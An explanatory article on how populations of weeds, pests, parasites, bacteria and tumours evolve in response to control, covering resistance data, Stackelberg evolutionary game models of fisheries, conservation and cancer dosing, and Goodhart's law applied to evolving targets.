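# AI controllers of living populations that evolve in response

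## How a controlled population evolves in response to control

Farmers spray weeds, doctors prescribe antibiotics and cancer drugs, and pest managers set traps and baits. Each repeatedly observes a living population and chooses how to act on it. Whatever makes these choices is the controller, which can be a person, a fixed rule such as a spraying calendar, or an AI system. If the organisms that survive an action differ from those that die, and their offspring inherit the difference, the controller next acts on a changed population, usually one that is harder to kill.

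The effect is much older than synthetic chemicals. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the time of King James I of Scotland, who heard that cod seemed smaller than before. The paper also describes weeds whose seedlings shifted their timing in response to hand weeding, and whose seeds changed size in response to sorting. Yet *When Policy Shapes Selection* (Honasoge, Lubrano Lavadera and colleagues, 2026) argues that most conservation policy still treats populations as if they did not evolve.

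### Variation, selection and resistance

A selection pressure is any condition, such as frost or a herbicide, under which some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Resistance is a heritable change that lets an organism survive a treatment that used to kill or stop it. Coates, Phillips and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evolution of salmon lice in response to management strategies* that a population can adapt to a control method if the method selects on some trait and that trait varies genetically in the population. Salmon lice, which are parasites of farmed fish, have become resistant to at least four of the five main types of chemical that farmers have used on them. On one farm, hydrogen peroxide removed 75% of lice at first but 8% after eight years of use. Farmers used the one type without reported resistance relatively little.

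A population can carry resistance to a treatment before the treatment exists. Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel (2013), in *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides*, sampled leaves from 734 dried specimens of black-grass, a weed of cereal fields, collected by botanists between 1788 and 1975. They could read the relevant gene in 685 of them. One plant, picked near Bordeaux in 1888, carried a variant that protects against a class of herbicides first sold in France in 1978. This puts the variant's frequency at roughly 7 in 10,000 gene copies, whereas earlier work had assumed about one in a billion, the rate at which such a mutation newly arises. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one plant and botanists liked to pick vigorous ones.

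In *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass*, Kersten, Chang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They sequenced the genes that herbicides target in plants from 47 populations across Europe and compared the patterns with simulated histories. The data best fitted histories in which resistance came mostly from variants present before spraying, with new mutations playing a minor role.

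### A worked example

In a hypothetical population, suppose that one organism in a million is resistant, that each treatment kills 95% of susceptible organisms and no resistant ones, and that the survivors of both kinds then breed at the same rate. Because only 5 of every 100 susceptible organisms survive a treatment, each round multiplies the odds of resistance (the ratio of resistant to susceptible organisms) by 100/5 = 20.

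| Treatments so far | Resistant per susceptible organism | Resistant share | Share the next treatment kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 14% | 82% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 76% | 23% |
| 6 | 64 | 98% | 1.5% |

A controller that monitors only the kill rate gets almost no warning of resistance. Four treatments in a row kill 94% or 95% of the population, the fifth kills 82%, and the sixth kills 23%. The ratio of resistant to susceptible organisms grew by the same factor each time, but resistant organisms were too rare to lower the kill rate much until the fifth treatment.

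With a treatment that kills only 50% of the susceptible organisms, the odds double each round instead, and they take about 20 rounds to become even, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. In general, if p is the starting share of resistant organisms and k the fraction of susceptible ones that each treatment kills, then

rounds to even odds ≈ ln(1/p) / ln(1/(1 − k)).

The time resistance takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of its initial rarity, so starting rare delays it little. At a 95% kill, resistance that starts at one in a billion takes only 2.3 more rounds to reach a given share than resistance that starts at one in a million. If one plant in 685 were resistant at the start, as in the herbarium sample, resistant plants would make up 92% of the population after three rounds. The gentler treatment delays resistance far more, but it leaves half the susceptible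 pests alive each round to go on doing damage.

The example leaves out new mutation, migration and the slower growth that resistance can cause. The slower growth matters most when treatment stops. A change that disables a drug's target often also impairs some function of the cell, so resistant organisms grow more slowly than susceptible ones where there is no drug. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) pooled measurements on 179 mutations from eight species of bacteria. The experiments grew a resistant strain together with an otherwise identical susceptible one, without the drug, and recorded which strain's share of the population increased. Mean relative fitness was 0.88, which means that on average a resistant strain completes about 0.88 doublings in the time the susceptible one completes one.

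In the worked example, that fitness cost reduces the odds of resistance by about 8% per generation once treatment ends. The population, 76% resistant after five treatments, would need about 14 generations without treatment to fall to 50% and about 180 to return to one in a million.

Even that is optimistic, because the average includes mutations that reduce fitness little or not at all. *Evolution of beta-lactam resistance causes fitness reductions* (2025) reports that most clones of *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that infects people, grew worse without the drug than their ancestor after evolving under antibiotics, but three did not. Coates and colleagues found no report that resistance significantly reduces fitness in salmon lice, and resistant strains persist in regions where farmers do not use the chemicals. *Alterations in Life-History Associated With Non-target-site Herbicide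 Resistance in Alopecurus myosuroides* (2019) reports that resistance to one class of herbicide has limited direct effects on reproduction in black-grass, though it alters how seeds germinate and establish.

Organisms can also recover growth lost to resistance through a compensatory mutation, a second change elsewhere in the genome that leaves the resistance intact. *Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* (2024) reports an experiment that kept sixteen slow-growing resistant mutants in the antibiotic for 100 generations. Most made up the lost growth partly or completely. Because the antibiotic was present throughout, the experiment doesn't show how fast compensation happens during a break from treatment. It does explain how a strain can come out of a long course of treatment still resistant and with no growth disadvantage. The review *Molecular insights into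 antimicrobial resistance in human bacterial pathogens* (2026) describes such strains persisting and spreading after the drug is gone. Clinical experience fits this. Melnyk and colleagues cite studies in which resistance declined after doctors stopped using a drug, others in which it stayed common, and one in which it rose.

New mutations and migration introduce resistance that was absent at the start. Turra, Angonese and colleagues (2026), in *Legacy of Recurrent Gene Flow and Evidence of Independent Evolution*, studied weedy rice in Brazil, where farmers have grown herbicide-resistant rice for nearly two decades. The weed can acquire resistance by crossing with the crop or through its own mutations. Migration may also help the controller when susceptible organisms arrive from an untreated area, called a refuge, and breed with the resistant ones.

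### Plasticity and learned avoidance

A treated population can change its behaviour without any change in its genes. This is called plasticity, and learning is one form of it. The difference between plasticity and evolution matters to a controller because it affects how long a response lasts and how far it can go. A plastic response stays within a range the organism already had, and may reverse soon after treatment stops. A learned response is lost when the animal dies, unless others learn it too. Offspring inherit an evolved response, and further selection can build on it.

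Malaria mosquitoes show how hard it is to distinguish an evolved change from a plastic one by observing behaviour alone. After households began to sleep under insecticide-treated nets, many mosquito populations shifted towards biting outdoors and earlier in the evening. In *Heritability of biting time behaviours in the major African malaria vector*, Govella, Johnson and colleagues (2023) call an evolved shift behavioural resistance and a plastic one behavioural resilience. To test whether selection could act on biting time, they caught wild females in Tanzania at different hours, bred two further generations, and released 5,850 of the granddaughters into a large enclosure with a human volunteer. Of the early biters' granddaughters, 41% bit early, compared with 24% of the late biters' granddaughters.

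The experiment gave an estimated heritability of 0.11 for biting time. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to inherited differences, from 0 to 1. Geneticists predict the change in the next generation by multiplying heritability by the difference between the average of the breeding parents and that of the whole population. With a heritability of 0.11, if the mosquitoes that lived to breed bit 60 minutes earlier than average, their offspring would bite about 7 minutes earlier than that average. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.003 to 0.208, so the experiment supports some inherited component but does not establish how fast biting time would evolve. It also did not test whether selection by nets caused the shifts in the wild.

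Learning can be much faster than evolution. In *Standardised bioassays reveal that mosquitoes learn to avoid compounds*, Sougoufara, Yorkston-Dives and colleagues (2022) exposed females of two mosquito species once to an insecticide, at a dose that most survived. They then placed a treated net with holes in it between the mosquitoes and a host. In the yellow fever mosquito, 58% of inexperienced females got through and fed, compared with 15% of experienced ones, and 12% of inexperienced females survived, compared with 38% of experienced ones. In a separate test without contact with the insecticide, experienced females mostly rested away from its smell, while inexperienced ones showed no preference. The first exposure killed 30 to 40% of the females, so the experienced group was also somewhat hardier, but hardiness alone would not explain an aversion to the smell. The next generation does not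 inherit this learned avoidance.

Avoidance can be inherited as well. Some populations of the German cockroach refuse glucose, the sugar in many poisoned baits, because a change in a single gene makes glucose trigger their bitter-taste cells. *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues, 2017) reports on 48 caged populations, each founded with equal numbers of glucose-averse and ordinary insects and kept for a year without bait. If the two types had been equally fit, a quarter of the insects should have accepted glucose at the end. More than a quarter did on every diet tested, and the shift came earliest where all the food contained glucose. The aversion therefore reduces fitness when there is no bait, and part of the reason may be that it interferes with mating. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance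 in Urban Pests* (2026) reports that averse females reject the sugary secretion males use to court them, and that the males' secretion has since changed in composition, which restored their mating success.

Both kinds of avoidance can occur with the same product. *Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Exhibit Decreased Repellency by DEET following Previous Exposure* (2013) cites evidence that insensitivity to the repellent DEET can be genetic and subject to selection, and other evidence that insects can lose their response through exposure alone. Researchers can tell the two apart by breeding from the animals that show the behaviour and testing descendants that have never been exposed to the treatment, as Govella's team did.

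### Objectives, states and discounting

An objective is the quantity a controller is built to maximize or minimize, such as the number of weeds standing at harvest or the months until a tumour grows back. The usual mathematical model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and the action, the probability of each next state doesn't depend on earlier history.

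Evolving populations fit this model only if the state includes their genetic make-up. Suppose two fields have a thousand weeds each, but hardly any are resistant in the first and 76% are in the second. By the worked example's figures, the same spray kills 95% of the weeds in the first field and 23% in the second. A controller that records only the number of weeds cannot tell the fields apart, so the spray appears to follow different rules in each. Engineers call a system non-stationary when the rules by which it changes vary over time. In this simple case, adding the resistant share to the state removes the apparent difference in rules, but a real controller often cannot measure that share, and it cannot list in advance every variant that might arise.

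Reinforcement learning is a way to train a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward in total, including reward that arrives later. To add up rewards at different times, designers usually multiply each by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, once for every step it lies in the future:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

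where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.5, a reward five steps ahead counts for 3% of its face value; with γ = 0.95, it counts for 77%. In the worked example the treatment collapses five steps after the first application, so the choice of γ decides how heavily that collapse weighs on the first decision.

### How evolution differs from an opponent that plans

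Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, applies to diseases and pests as well as to people. In *Steering Evolution Strategically*, Sandholm (2015) proposed modeling medical treatment as a game between a treater and a disease in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The treater can play it safe by computing a plan that does well even if the disease always responds in the way that is worst for the treater. Sandholm thinks this can be too cautious, because evolution "does not look ahead in the game tree". At the other extreme, one can model the treater as the only player and the disease as part of the environment, which gives a decision process like the one above.

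A scheming opponent could hold back its best defence until the controller had committed itself, or accept losses now to mislead the controller about what would come later. Learning software can do something similar. The forum post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes agents that model how their actions will change what another agent learns. When a controller faces an evolving population, only the controller can do this. In the models of Stein and colleagues, the manager anticipates the population's response, while the population can only adapt to actions the manager has already taken. Likewise, *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* (2024) treats the physician as the rational player and lets natural selection determine which cells emerge. The black-grass plant of 1888 was resistant to a herbicide ninety years before the herbicide existed,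 but this was an accident, because selection could not have prepared it for a future product.

Because evolution lacks foresight, a controller could set what Sandholm calls traps, which are treatments that steer a disease into a state in which a later treatment works especially well, even if the patient does worse at first. Sandholm offered this as a "wild idea". He also pointed out that most medical treatment is short-sighted too, and loses this advantage by aiming for immediate improvement.

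A population can also adapt only through variants it already has or can soon acquire. If one organism in a million is resistant, a population of a thousand will most likely contain none, and a fast campaign may eradicate it before one appears. Honasoge and colleagues consider this realistic in bounded places such as islands, where new arrivals are unlikely. They expect intense control to provoke resistance instead across a continent, where reinvasion is repeated and data are poor.

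A third difference is that a population's adaptations reduce its fitness in other ways. This is the least dependable difference, because many resistant weeds, lice and bacteria show little or no loss of fitness.

In other respects an evolving population is the harder opponent. It cannot be bluffed or deterred, and selection acts on many variants in it at once. Kersten and colleagues found resistance in one target gene in 27 black-grass populations. Of these, 23 had at least two distinct resistant versions of the gene, and one had ten. A population also needs no model of what the controller wants. It adapts, as Honasoge and colleagues put it, to the structure of management and not to its stated objectives. If a farmer means to protect the harvest but removes only the weeds visible in May, selection favours weeds that come up in June.

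### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as when planning for evolution is worthwhile, but not whether a given weed or tumour meets those assumptions. Simulations let researchers train an AI controller over many generations inexpensively, though the simulated organisms can evolve only in ways the programmer allowed. Laboratory experiments involve real mutations and biological trade-offs, but in small, closed populations. Clinical trials measure whether patients benefit, usually with few participants. Farm records cover whole regions and decades, but farmers choose treatments for their own reasons, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Machines already used in fields and traps show what automated control does outside the laboratory, but only over the generations of pests exposed to them so far.

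## Game theory of a planner facing an evolving population

In simple models, we can calculate exactly how much a controller gains by planning for evolution instead of reacting to it. These models derive from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 analysis of markets in which one powerful firm, the leader, acts first and weaker firms, the followers, adjust. The leader does best by predicting the followers' response before it acts. In a Stackelberg evolutionary game, the follower is an evolving population. Stein and colleagues set out a general theory of such games and applied it to fisheries, tumours and pests.

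### The players and the equations

The leader chooses an action m, such as a fishing effort or a drug dose. In the simplest version, m is a single constant number. The model describes the population by its size x and a trait u, such as body size or level of resistance, that its members share.

A function G gives fitness, meaning the growth rate per individual. Its full form is G(v, u, x, m), because the fitness of one individual depends on its own trait v, the trait u of the others, their number x, and the leader's action m. Two equations then describe how the population responds:

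x′ = x · G, with v set equal to u

u′ = σ · ∂G/∂v, with v set equal to u

The prime means the rate of change over time. In the first equation, if G is 0.1 per year, a population of 1,000 is growing by 100 a year, and if G is zero, the population is steady. In the second, ∂G/∂v is the fitness an individual would gain, per unit of trait, by having a slightly higher trait than everyone else. When this slope is positive, individuals with higher values leave more offspring and the common trait rises, until the slope reaches zero and the trait stops changing. The factor σ (sigma) is the speed of evolution, so the trait never changes if σ is zero. σ depends on heritability and on how much genetic variation the population contains.

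For a given action m and trait u, the population size settles at x\*(m, u). The trait settles at u\*(m), which is normally an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. The leader scores the outcome with an objective Q(m, u, x), such as profit or a patient's quality of life.

### Three planners

Stein and colleagues compare three ways of choosing m. In the first, the planner applies the maximum and keeps it there, ignoring any response.

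The second planner foresees changes in numbers but not in the trait. A fishery manager who plans this way knows that heavier fishing leaves fewer fish, and chooses the m that maximizes Q(m, u, x\*(m, u)), holding u at its present value. The fish then evolve, the manager recalculates m for the new trait, and the cycle repeats. The process settles where m is the best reply to u and u is the evolved reply to m. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing alone. Machine-learning researchers study a similar loop, in which predictions change what they predict, as performative prediction.

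The third planner knows the response curve u\*(m) in advance and chooses m to maximize Q(m, u\*(m), x\*(m, u\*(m))). The result is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Once the system has settled, this planner never scores lower than the second, because the Nash outcome also lies on the response curve and the third planner could always choose it.

### A fishery worked through

One of the paper's examples is simple enough to solve by hand. The fitness of a fish with trait v, and the manager's profit, are

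G = r(1 − x/K(v)) − H(v, m)

Q = H(u, m) · x − c · m

where K(v) = Kmax · exp(−v²/σK²) is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support, and H(v, m) = m · exp(−v²/σH²) is the catch per fish. The trait stands for something like choice of habitat or season of movement. Fish with v = 0 have the best access to food, but the fleet has also built its gear to catch exactly those fish. A fish that departs from 0 in either direction feeds less well and is harder to catch. The published parameters are r = 1, Kmax = 10,000, σK = 0.55, σH = 0.50 and a cost of c = 500 per unit of effort.

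Under light fishing the fish stay at u = 0. Above an effort of about 0.45, evasion is worth its cost in food, and the single stable trait splits into two, one on each side of 0. Setting both G and ∂G/∂v to zero shows what happens beyond that point. The catch per fish becomes

H = σH²/(σH² + σK²) = 0.25/0.5525 ≈ 0.4525

whatever the effort. The fish evolve just far enough to cancel any extra fishing, and because evasive fish feed less well, the habitat supports fewer of them.

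| Planner | Effort m | Trait u | Fish x | Catch | Profit Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant maximum (m = 1) | 1.00 | ±0.45 | 2,843 | 1,286 | 786 |
| Reacts (Nash) | 0.64 | ±0.30 | 4,095 | 1,853 | 1,531 |
| Anticipates (Stackelberg) | 0.45 | 0 | 5,475 | 2,477 | 2,251 |

Stein and colleagues report the threshold. They also report that the Stackelberg planner stops exactly there, while the Nash planner goes beyond it. The other figures come from solving their equations with their parameters.

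The two better planners start out almost identically. While the fish are still at u = 0, profit is 9,500m − 10,000m², which is highest at m = 0.475. A manager who ignores evolution therefore begins 5% above the threshold and earns 2,256. A manager who anticipates evolution stops at the threshold and earns 2,251, or 0.2% less. But at 0.475 the fish begin to evolve evasion, and the best reply to more evasive fish is more effort. The first manager gradually increases effort to 0.64, by which point profit has fallen by a third, and would have had no reason to suspect a mistake from the early profits.

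### When anticipation gains nothing

Stein and colleagues also proved when the second and third planners choose the same action. When the third planner considers raising m slightly, the calculation includes a term that the second planner leaves out:

(du\*/dm) · [∂Q/∂u + (∂Q/∂x) · (∂x\*/∂u)]

The first factor is how far the trait would evolve in response to the change. The bracketed term is how much that evolution would matter to the leader, either directly or through the population's size. If either is zero, foresight makes no difference.

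The first factor is zero when the action does not affect the trait, as with fishing below 0.45. The bracket is zero when the leader cares only about population size and individuals affect one another only through their numbers, not through their traits. Selection then brings the population to the trait that maximizes its size under the leader's action. Near that maximum, a small shift in the trait hardly changes the population's size, so a planner who ignores the shift loses nothing.

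A pest manager who only counts pests could be in this position. Stein and colleagues think most real cases are different, because managers usually care about traits too. The theorem also compares only the states in which everything has settled, so foresight could still help before then, for example when a spray works for a few seasons and then fails.

### Rescue, suicide and hidden losses in conservation

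Conservation managers want the population to survive, and evolution can help or harm its chances. Honasoge and colleagues study a manager who decides what share E of an area to leave wild. A population needs at least a critical share, Ec, to grow at all. An evolving trait u, such as better dispersal or earlier maturity, lowers that share according to Ec = a/(b + u). With a = 0.5 and b = 1, a population at u = 0 needs half the area and one at u = 1 needs a quarter. A higher u also has a drawback for the population, and the outcome depends on what that drawback affects.

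Suppose first that tolerant individuals reproduce more slowly. When the manager shrinks the reserve, selection raises tolerance until the benefit of more tolerance no longer outweighs the lost reproduction. The population then persists under conditions that would have wiped out one that could not evolve. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue, and Honasoge and colleagues cite managed koalas in Victoria, Australia, as a recent case.

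Now suppose that tolerance instead lowers the carrying capacity. In the model, the capacity depends on the population's common trait u, while an individual's requirement depends on its own trait v. An individual slightly more tolerant than the rest therefore gets the whole benefit of its tolerance, while the entire population shares the loss of capacity. The slope ∂G/∂v stays positive for as long as the population exists, so tolerance keeps rising and the capacity keeps shrinking until the population is gone, an outcome called evolutionary suicide. In the simulations this happened in both rich and poor habitat, and only a population that did not evolve survived. A manager therefore cannot conclude that a species is safe just because it is adapting to a smaller reserve.

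A steady headcount can also mislead. In the rescue case, the population may hold its numbers in a reduced reserve even though its growth rate has fallen so far that a slight further cut would drive it extinct. When Honasoge and colleagues made competition between individuals depend on their traits, up to four types could coexist in rich habitat, fewer as E fell, and none once E was below about 0.6. The same total population could consist of different numbers of types, so a manager who tracks only the total may not notice that a type has disappeared, leaving the population with fewer heritable alternatives for meeting the next change.

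These thought experiments use chosen parameters, so they show that such outcomes are possible, not how common they are. Anticipating evolution does not always lead to gentler management, although the fishery might give that impression and Stein and colleagues observed this pattern in the models available in 2023. In one of the 2026 models, with a single type and trait-dependent competition, the planner who anticipates evolution protects less habitat than the one who reacts, and still scores higher. Which way to adjust depends on how selection works in the population, and a manager who misjudges this may adjust in the wrong direction.

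Evolution can also reduce some of the harm that a manager would otherwise have to control. Honasoge and colleagues describe garlic mustard, a Eurasian plant that invaded North American forests and suppressed native plants with toxins. Over roughly 50 years, selection favoured plants that produced less toxin, and the harm to native species declined.

### Tumours that can be stabilized

*Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* applies the theory to cancers that doctors cannot cure but might hold at a tolerable size. The tumour contains sensitive cells, which do not evolve, and resistant cells, whose level of resistance u rises or falls with the dose. More resistance means slower growth, and sensitive cells hinder resistant ones more than the reverse. The dose m runs from 0 to 1, the maximum tolerable dose. A tumour that settles above 70% of its carrying capacity counts as progressing,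 one that settles at zero as cured, and anything between as stabilized. For stabilized tumours the physician's objective is

Q = Qmax − c₁(x/K)² − c₂u² − c₃m²

so tumour size, resistance and toxicity each reduce the score.

With the main published parameters (Qmax = 1 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25), all three planners stabilize the tumour. The paper ranks the physician who anticipates evolution first and the maximum dose last. Solving its equations gives a dose of about 0.65 for the physician who anticipates evolution and 0.72 for the one who reacts to it. Their scores are 0.457 and 0.453 respectively, compared with 0.391 for the maximum dose.

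With these parameters, the maximum dose leaves the smallest tumour, at 54% of carrying capacity, compared with 67% for the reacting physician and 70% for the anticipating physician. The anticipating physician's treatment, the gentlest of the three, still scores best because the objective also penalizes toxicity and resistance. The case for a lower dose here depends on the objective's weights, which the paper proposes to set for each patient.

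The gain from foresight is also small, under 1%, compared with 47% in the fishery. A slightly different version of the tumour model in Stein and colleagues gives a similar margin, 0.466 against 0.463.

At 70%, the best dose holds the tumour exactly at the boundary between stability and progression, so a small error in predicting its response would let it grow past the limit. The paper argues that the physician would notice the growth, raise the dose a little and stabilize the tumour again. That requires frequent and accurate measurement. To find the right dose, the paper suggests lowering it in steps from the maximum or raising it in steps from a low starting dose. Trials of adaptive therapy already adjust or pause doses according to how each patient's tumour responds.

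### Which states a controller can reach

All the planners so far hold their action constant. In *Controllability in a Class of Cancer Therapy Models with Co-evolving Resistance*, Thomsen and Dubbeldam (2025) asked what a physician could achieve by varying the dose at will between zero and the most the patient can tolerate. Their model has two quantities, the number of tumour cells and their average resistance, and resistance changes slowly compared with cell numbers. They analysed tumours that no schedule of doses can cure.

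Their central idea is the controllable set, a region of states, each a combination of tumour size and resistance, within which some dosing schedule leads from any state to any other. They proved that every incurable tumour in the model eventually approaches one of these regions, whatever the schedule. Outside them, the physician can influence the tumour's path but cannot keep it in place. No dosing schedule can therefore contain a tumour for life in a target zone that lies wholly outside the controllable sets.

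Once the tumour enters some of these regions, no dosing can drive it out, which is good if resistance there is low and bad if it is high. The tumour can leave other regions but cannot return to them, so one badly timed dose can permanently end the physician's control over such a region.

What the regions look like depends on how resistance affects growth, and Thomsen and Dubbeldam work through four possibilities:

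- If resistance always slows growth, there is one large region. Pausing treatment makes the tumour sensitive again, and the physician can cycle between treatment and rest.
- If resistance has no cost, the region almost vanishes. Cells become highly resistant with or without the drug, and the dose makes little difference.
- If treatment creates a second favourable level of resistance beside the original one, a narrow range of doses gives three separate regions. A wider range merges them into one.
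- If low resistance is favourable only locally, while high resistance is better still, moderate treatment keeps the tumour near the low level. Strong treatment pushes it past the point of return, and resistance then keeps rising even after treatment stops.

A simulation of the last possibility used a controller that gave as little drug as possible while returning the tumour to its starting size at the end of each treatment period. From a starting resistance of 0.28587, the tumour settled into a cycle that could continue indefinitely. From 0.28585, resistance rose to a high level and the treatment failed. No clinical measurement could distinguish these two patients. The physician could have prevented the failure by watching for the edge of the region and choosing doses that led away from it, instead of minimizing the drug throughout.

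The second possibility is the most troubling in practice, because resistance in weeds, lice and bacteria often reduces fitness only slightly. Thomsen and Dubbeldam call the experimental evidence on such fitness losses in tumours inconclusive. They also do not expect the particular features they found to appear in models with more than two quantities.

A controller can also use the timing of its changes against the population. Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, split a population's long-run growth into two parts: the growth it would achieve if its mix of types were unrelated to current conditions, and the growth it gains by tracking conditions as they change. For an environment that alternates between two states, the gain from tracking is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of time spent in the first state, and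 to the average length of a cycle. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90 to 10 split. The population therefore gains little from tracking when the environment alternates very rapidly or spends almost all its time in one state. A drug schedule could exploit this, though it would not stop a type that tolerates both conditions.

### Unknown fitness, many traits and several leaders

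The Stackelberg planner has to know the fitness function. In the fishery model, the threshold for fishing effort is σH²/(σH² + σK²), where σH measures how far a fish's trait must shift before the gear becomes much less effective. If σH were 0.40 instead of 0.50, the threshold would be 0.35 instead of 0.45, and a manager still relying on 0.45 would set off the evasion the plan was meant to prevent. Fishing 10% above the true threshold reduces long-run profit by about 9%, while fishing 10% below it reduces profit by about 2%, so in this model an uncertain manager should err towards too little effort.

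Stein and colleagues concede that managers often do not know how fast a population will evolve, or even which trait will change, and lack the technology to monitor its mix of traits. They suggest starting with the reactive strategy as a probe, to see how quickly and in which direction the population evolves. This would be safe in the fishery, because the fish return to u = 0 once effort falls below the threshold. In the last of Thomsen and Dubbeldam's four possibilities, the same probe could push a tumour past the point from which it can return. Whether the probe is wise therefore depends on the function it is meant to reveal.

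The equation for u′ also assumes that the trait changes in small steps around a common value. This assumption does not hold when a single gene variant gives strong protection at once, as in black-grass. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such all-or-nothing traits need different treatment.

*Game Theory for Managing Evolving Systems* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to extend the theory to several traits, several controls and distinct life stages. In its fishery model, the manager chooses both fishing effort and the mesh size of the nets, and the stock has juveniles and adults. When only body size evolves, some policies are profitable and also keep a reasonable balance of young and old fish. When length and weight evolve separately, every profitable policy leaves the stock badly unbalanced, so a manager who modelled only body size would wrongly expect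 that some policy could achieve both goals.

The pest example has a different difficulty. A farmer with two pesticides can mix them in many proportions that earn nearly the same profit but lead to different levels of resistance. Profit is then little help in choosing a mixture, and the farmer cannot easily foresee which kind of resistance will evolve.

A two-drug cancer example from Kleshnina and colleagues is more encouraging. They modelled the tumour in two ways, with a separate cell type resistant to each drug or with one type resistant to both. The models gave markedly different predictions for treatment with a single drug, but similar ones for the Stackelberg combination of both drugs, which kept the tumour at a safe size in each model. A plan that works under competing models is more useful than one that is optimal under a single model, though this result comes from one numerical example.

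With more traits, the mathematics usually has no exact solution, and one action may have several possible evolutionary outcomes. A leader facing a rational follower could plan for the worst of them, but selection does not favour outcomes because they harm the leader. Kleshnina and colleagues suggest that the Nash strategy may then be less risky, although it gives up the likely gains from foresight. They add that a population may reach its resting point too slowly for the theory's comparisons to matter, and may pass through dangerous states on the way, such as a tumour too large to survive. They also write that leaders rarely have the perfect information the analysis assumes, and ask whether simple rules with "good enough" results would be better than an exact optimum.

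Most real populations have more than one controller. A government may set quotas to keep a fish stock healthy while competing fleets try to maximize their catch. A fleet that fishes less to prevent evasion bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals, so the fleets may fail to reach the Stackelberg effort even if every captain knows what it is. Kleshnina and colleagues propose a hierarchy of games in which the regulator anticipates the fleets and the fleets' combined fishing drives the evolution of the fish. Honasoge and colleagues describe the same structure for conservation, where the government affects the species through land users who anticipate its policy. Neither paper solves such a model.

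## Goodhart's law and predictions that change their target

The fishery manager who only reacts to evolving fish relies on a relationship between effort and profit that fishing itself changes. Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone puts pressure on them to control something. The law matters in AI because designers usually train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for their real goal, and stronger optimization puts more pressure on the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

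### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise:

M = G + noise

Part of the highest score on M is therefore probably luck. Suppose a farmer tries fifty herbicides on small plots and picks the one with the best result. If quality and luck vary by the same amount, only about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because the farmer can estimate the luck and subtract it. The two views are compatible because the subtraction corrects the farmer's expectations but does not reveal which herbicide is best.

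In the extremal variant, optimization pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than it does near the ground, so a formula fitted at low altitude fails higher up.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, building many windmills in one area may slow the wind enough to invalidate the measurements that justified building them.

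The adversarial variant involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect it.

### Whether evolution counts as an adversary

Resistant weeds undo the farmer's work, but they do not belong with the cobra breeders under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of the adversarial variant, which requires an agent with goals. In their main case, the agent also knows what the regulator will measure. A weed population has neither goals nor knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied AI systems that over-optimize a learned proxy for quality, uses a similarly strict definition. It describes the adversarial variant as active manipulation of the proxy, and treats it as unlikely in the models of that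 time because they were too weak.

The causal and extremal variants explain resistance without any agent. In the causal variant, spraying removes susceptible weeds and so changes how many weeds the next dose kills. In the extremal variant, repeated spraying makes the population mostly resistant, a condition in which the farmer never measured how many weeds a dose kills. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, as the kill rate did in the worked example of resistance.

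Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only in a footnote, as a form of selection pressure in which the states selected in one generation shape those that are likely in the next. They leave it out of their models, but inheritance matters for the regressional variant. In their model, selecting on a noisy measure does not make the noise larger in the next round, whereas selection in a breeding population can widen the gap between proxy and goal. Suppose a farmer judges success by the weeds visible in May, and the weeds that survive emerge ten days later than average. If emergence date has a heritability of 0.3, the next generation emerges about three days later than the last, and selection starts again from there. The gap can also grow in a more elaborate way, when weeds evolve to resemble the crop.

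The classification matters in practice because a regulator can sometimes protect a metric from people by keeping it secret, but secrecy does not prevent selection, which depends on which organisms die and not on what anyone knows. Changing the treatment may still help because different variants survive the new one, whether or not the change is a surprise. The adversarial form of Goodhart's law does apply to the people around a controlled population. In the cobra story, for example, the hunters responded to the reward without any need for the snakes to evolve.

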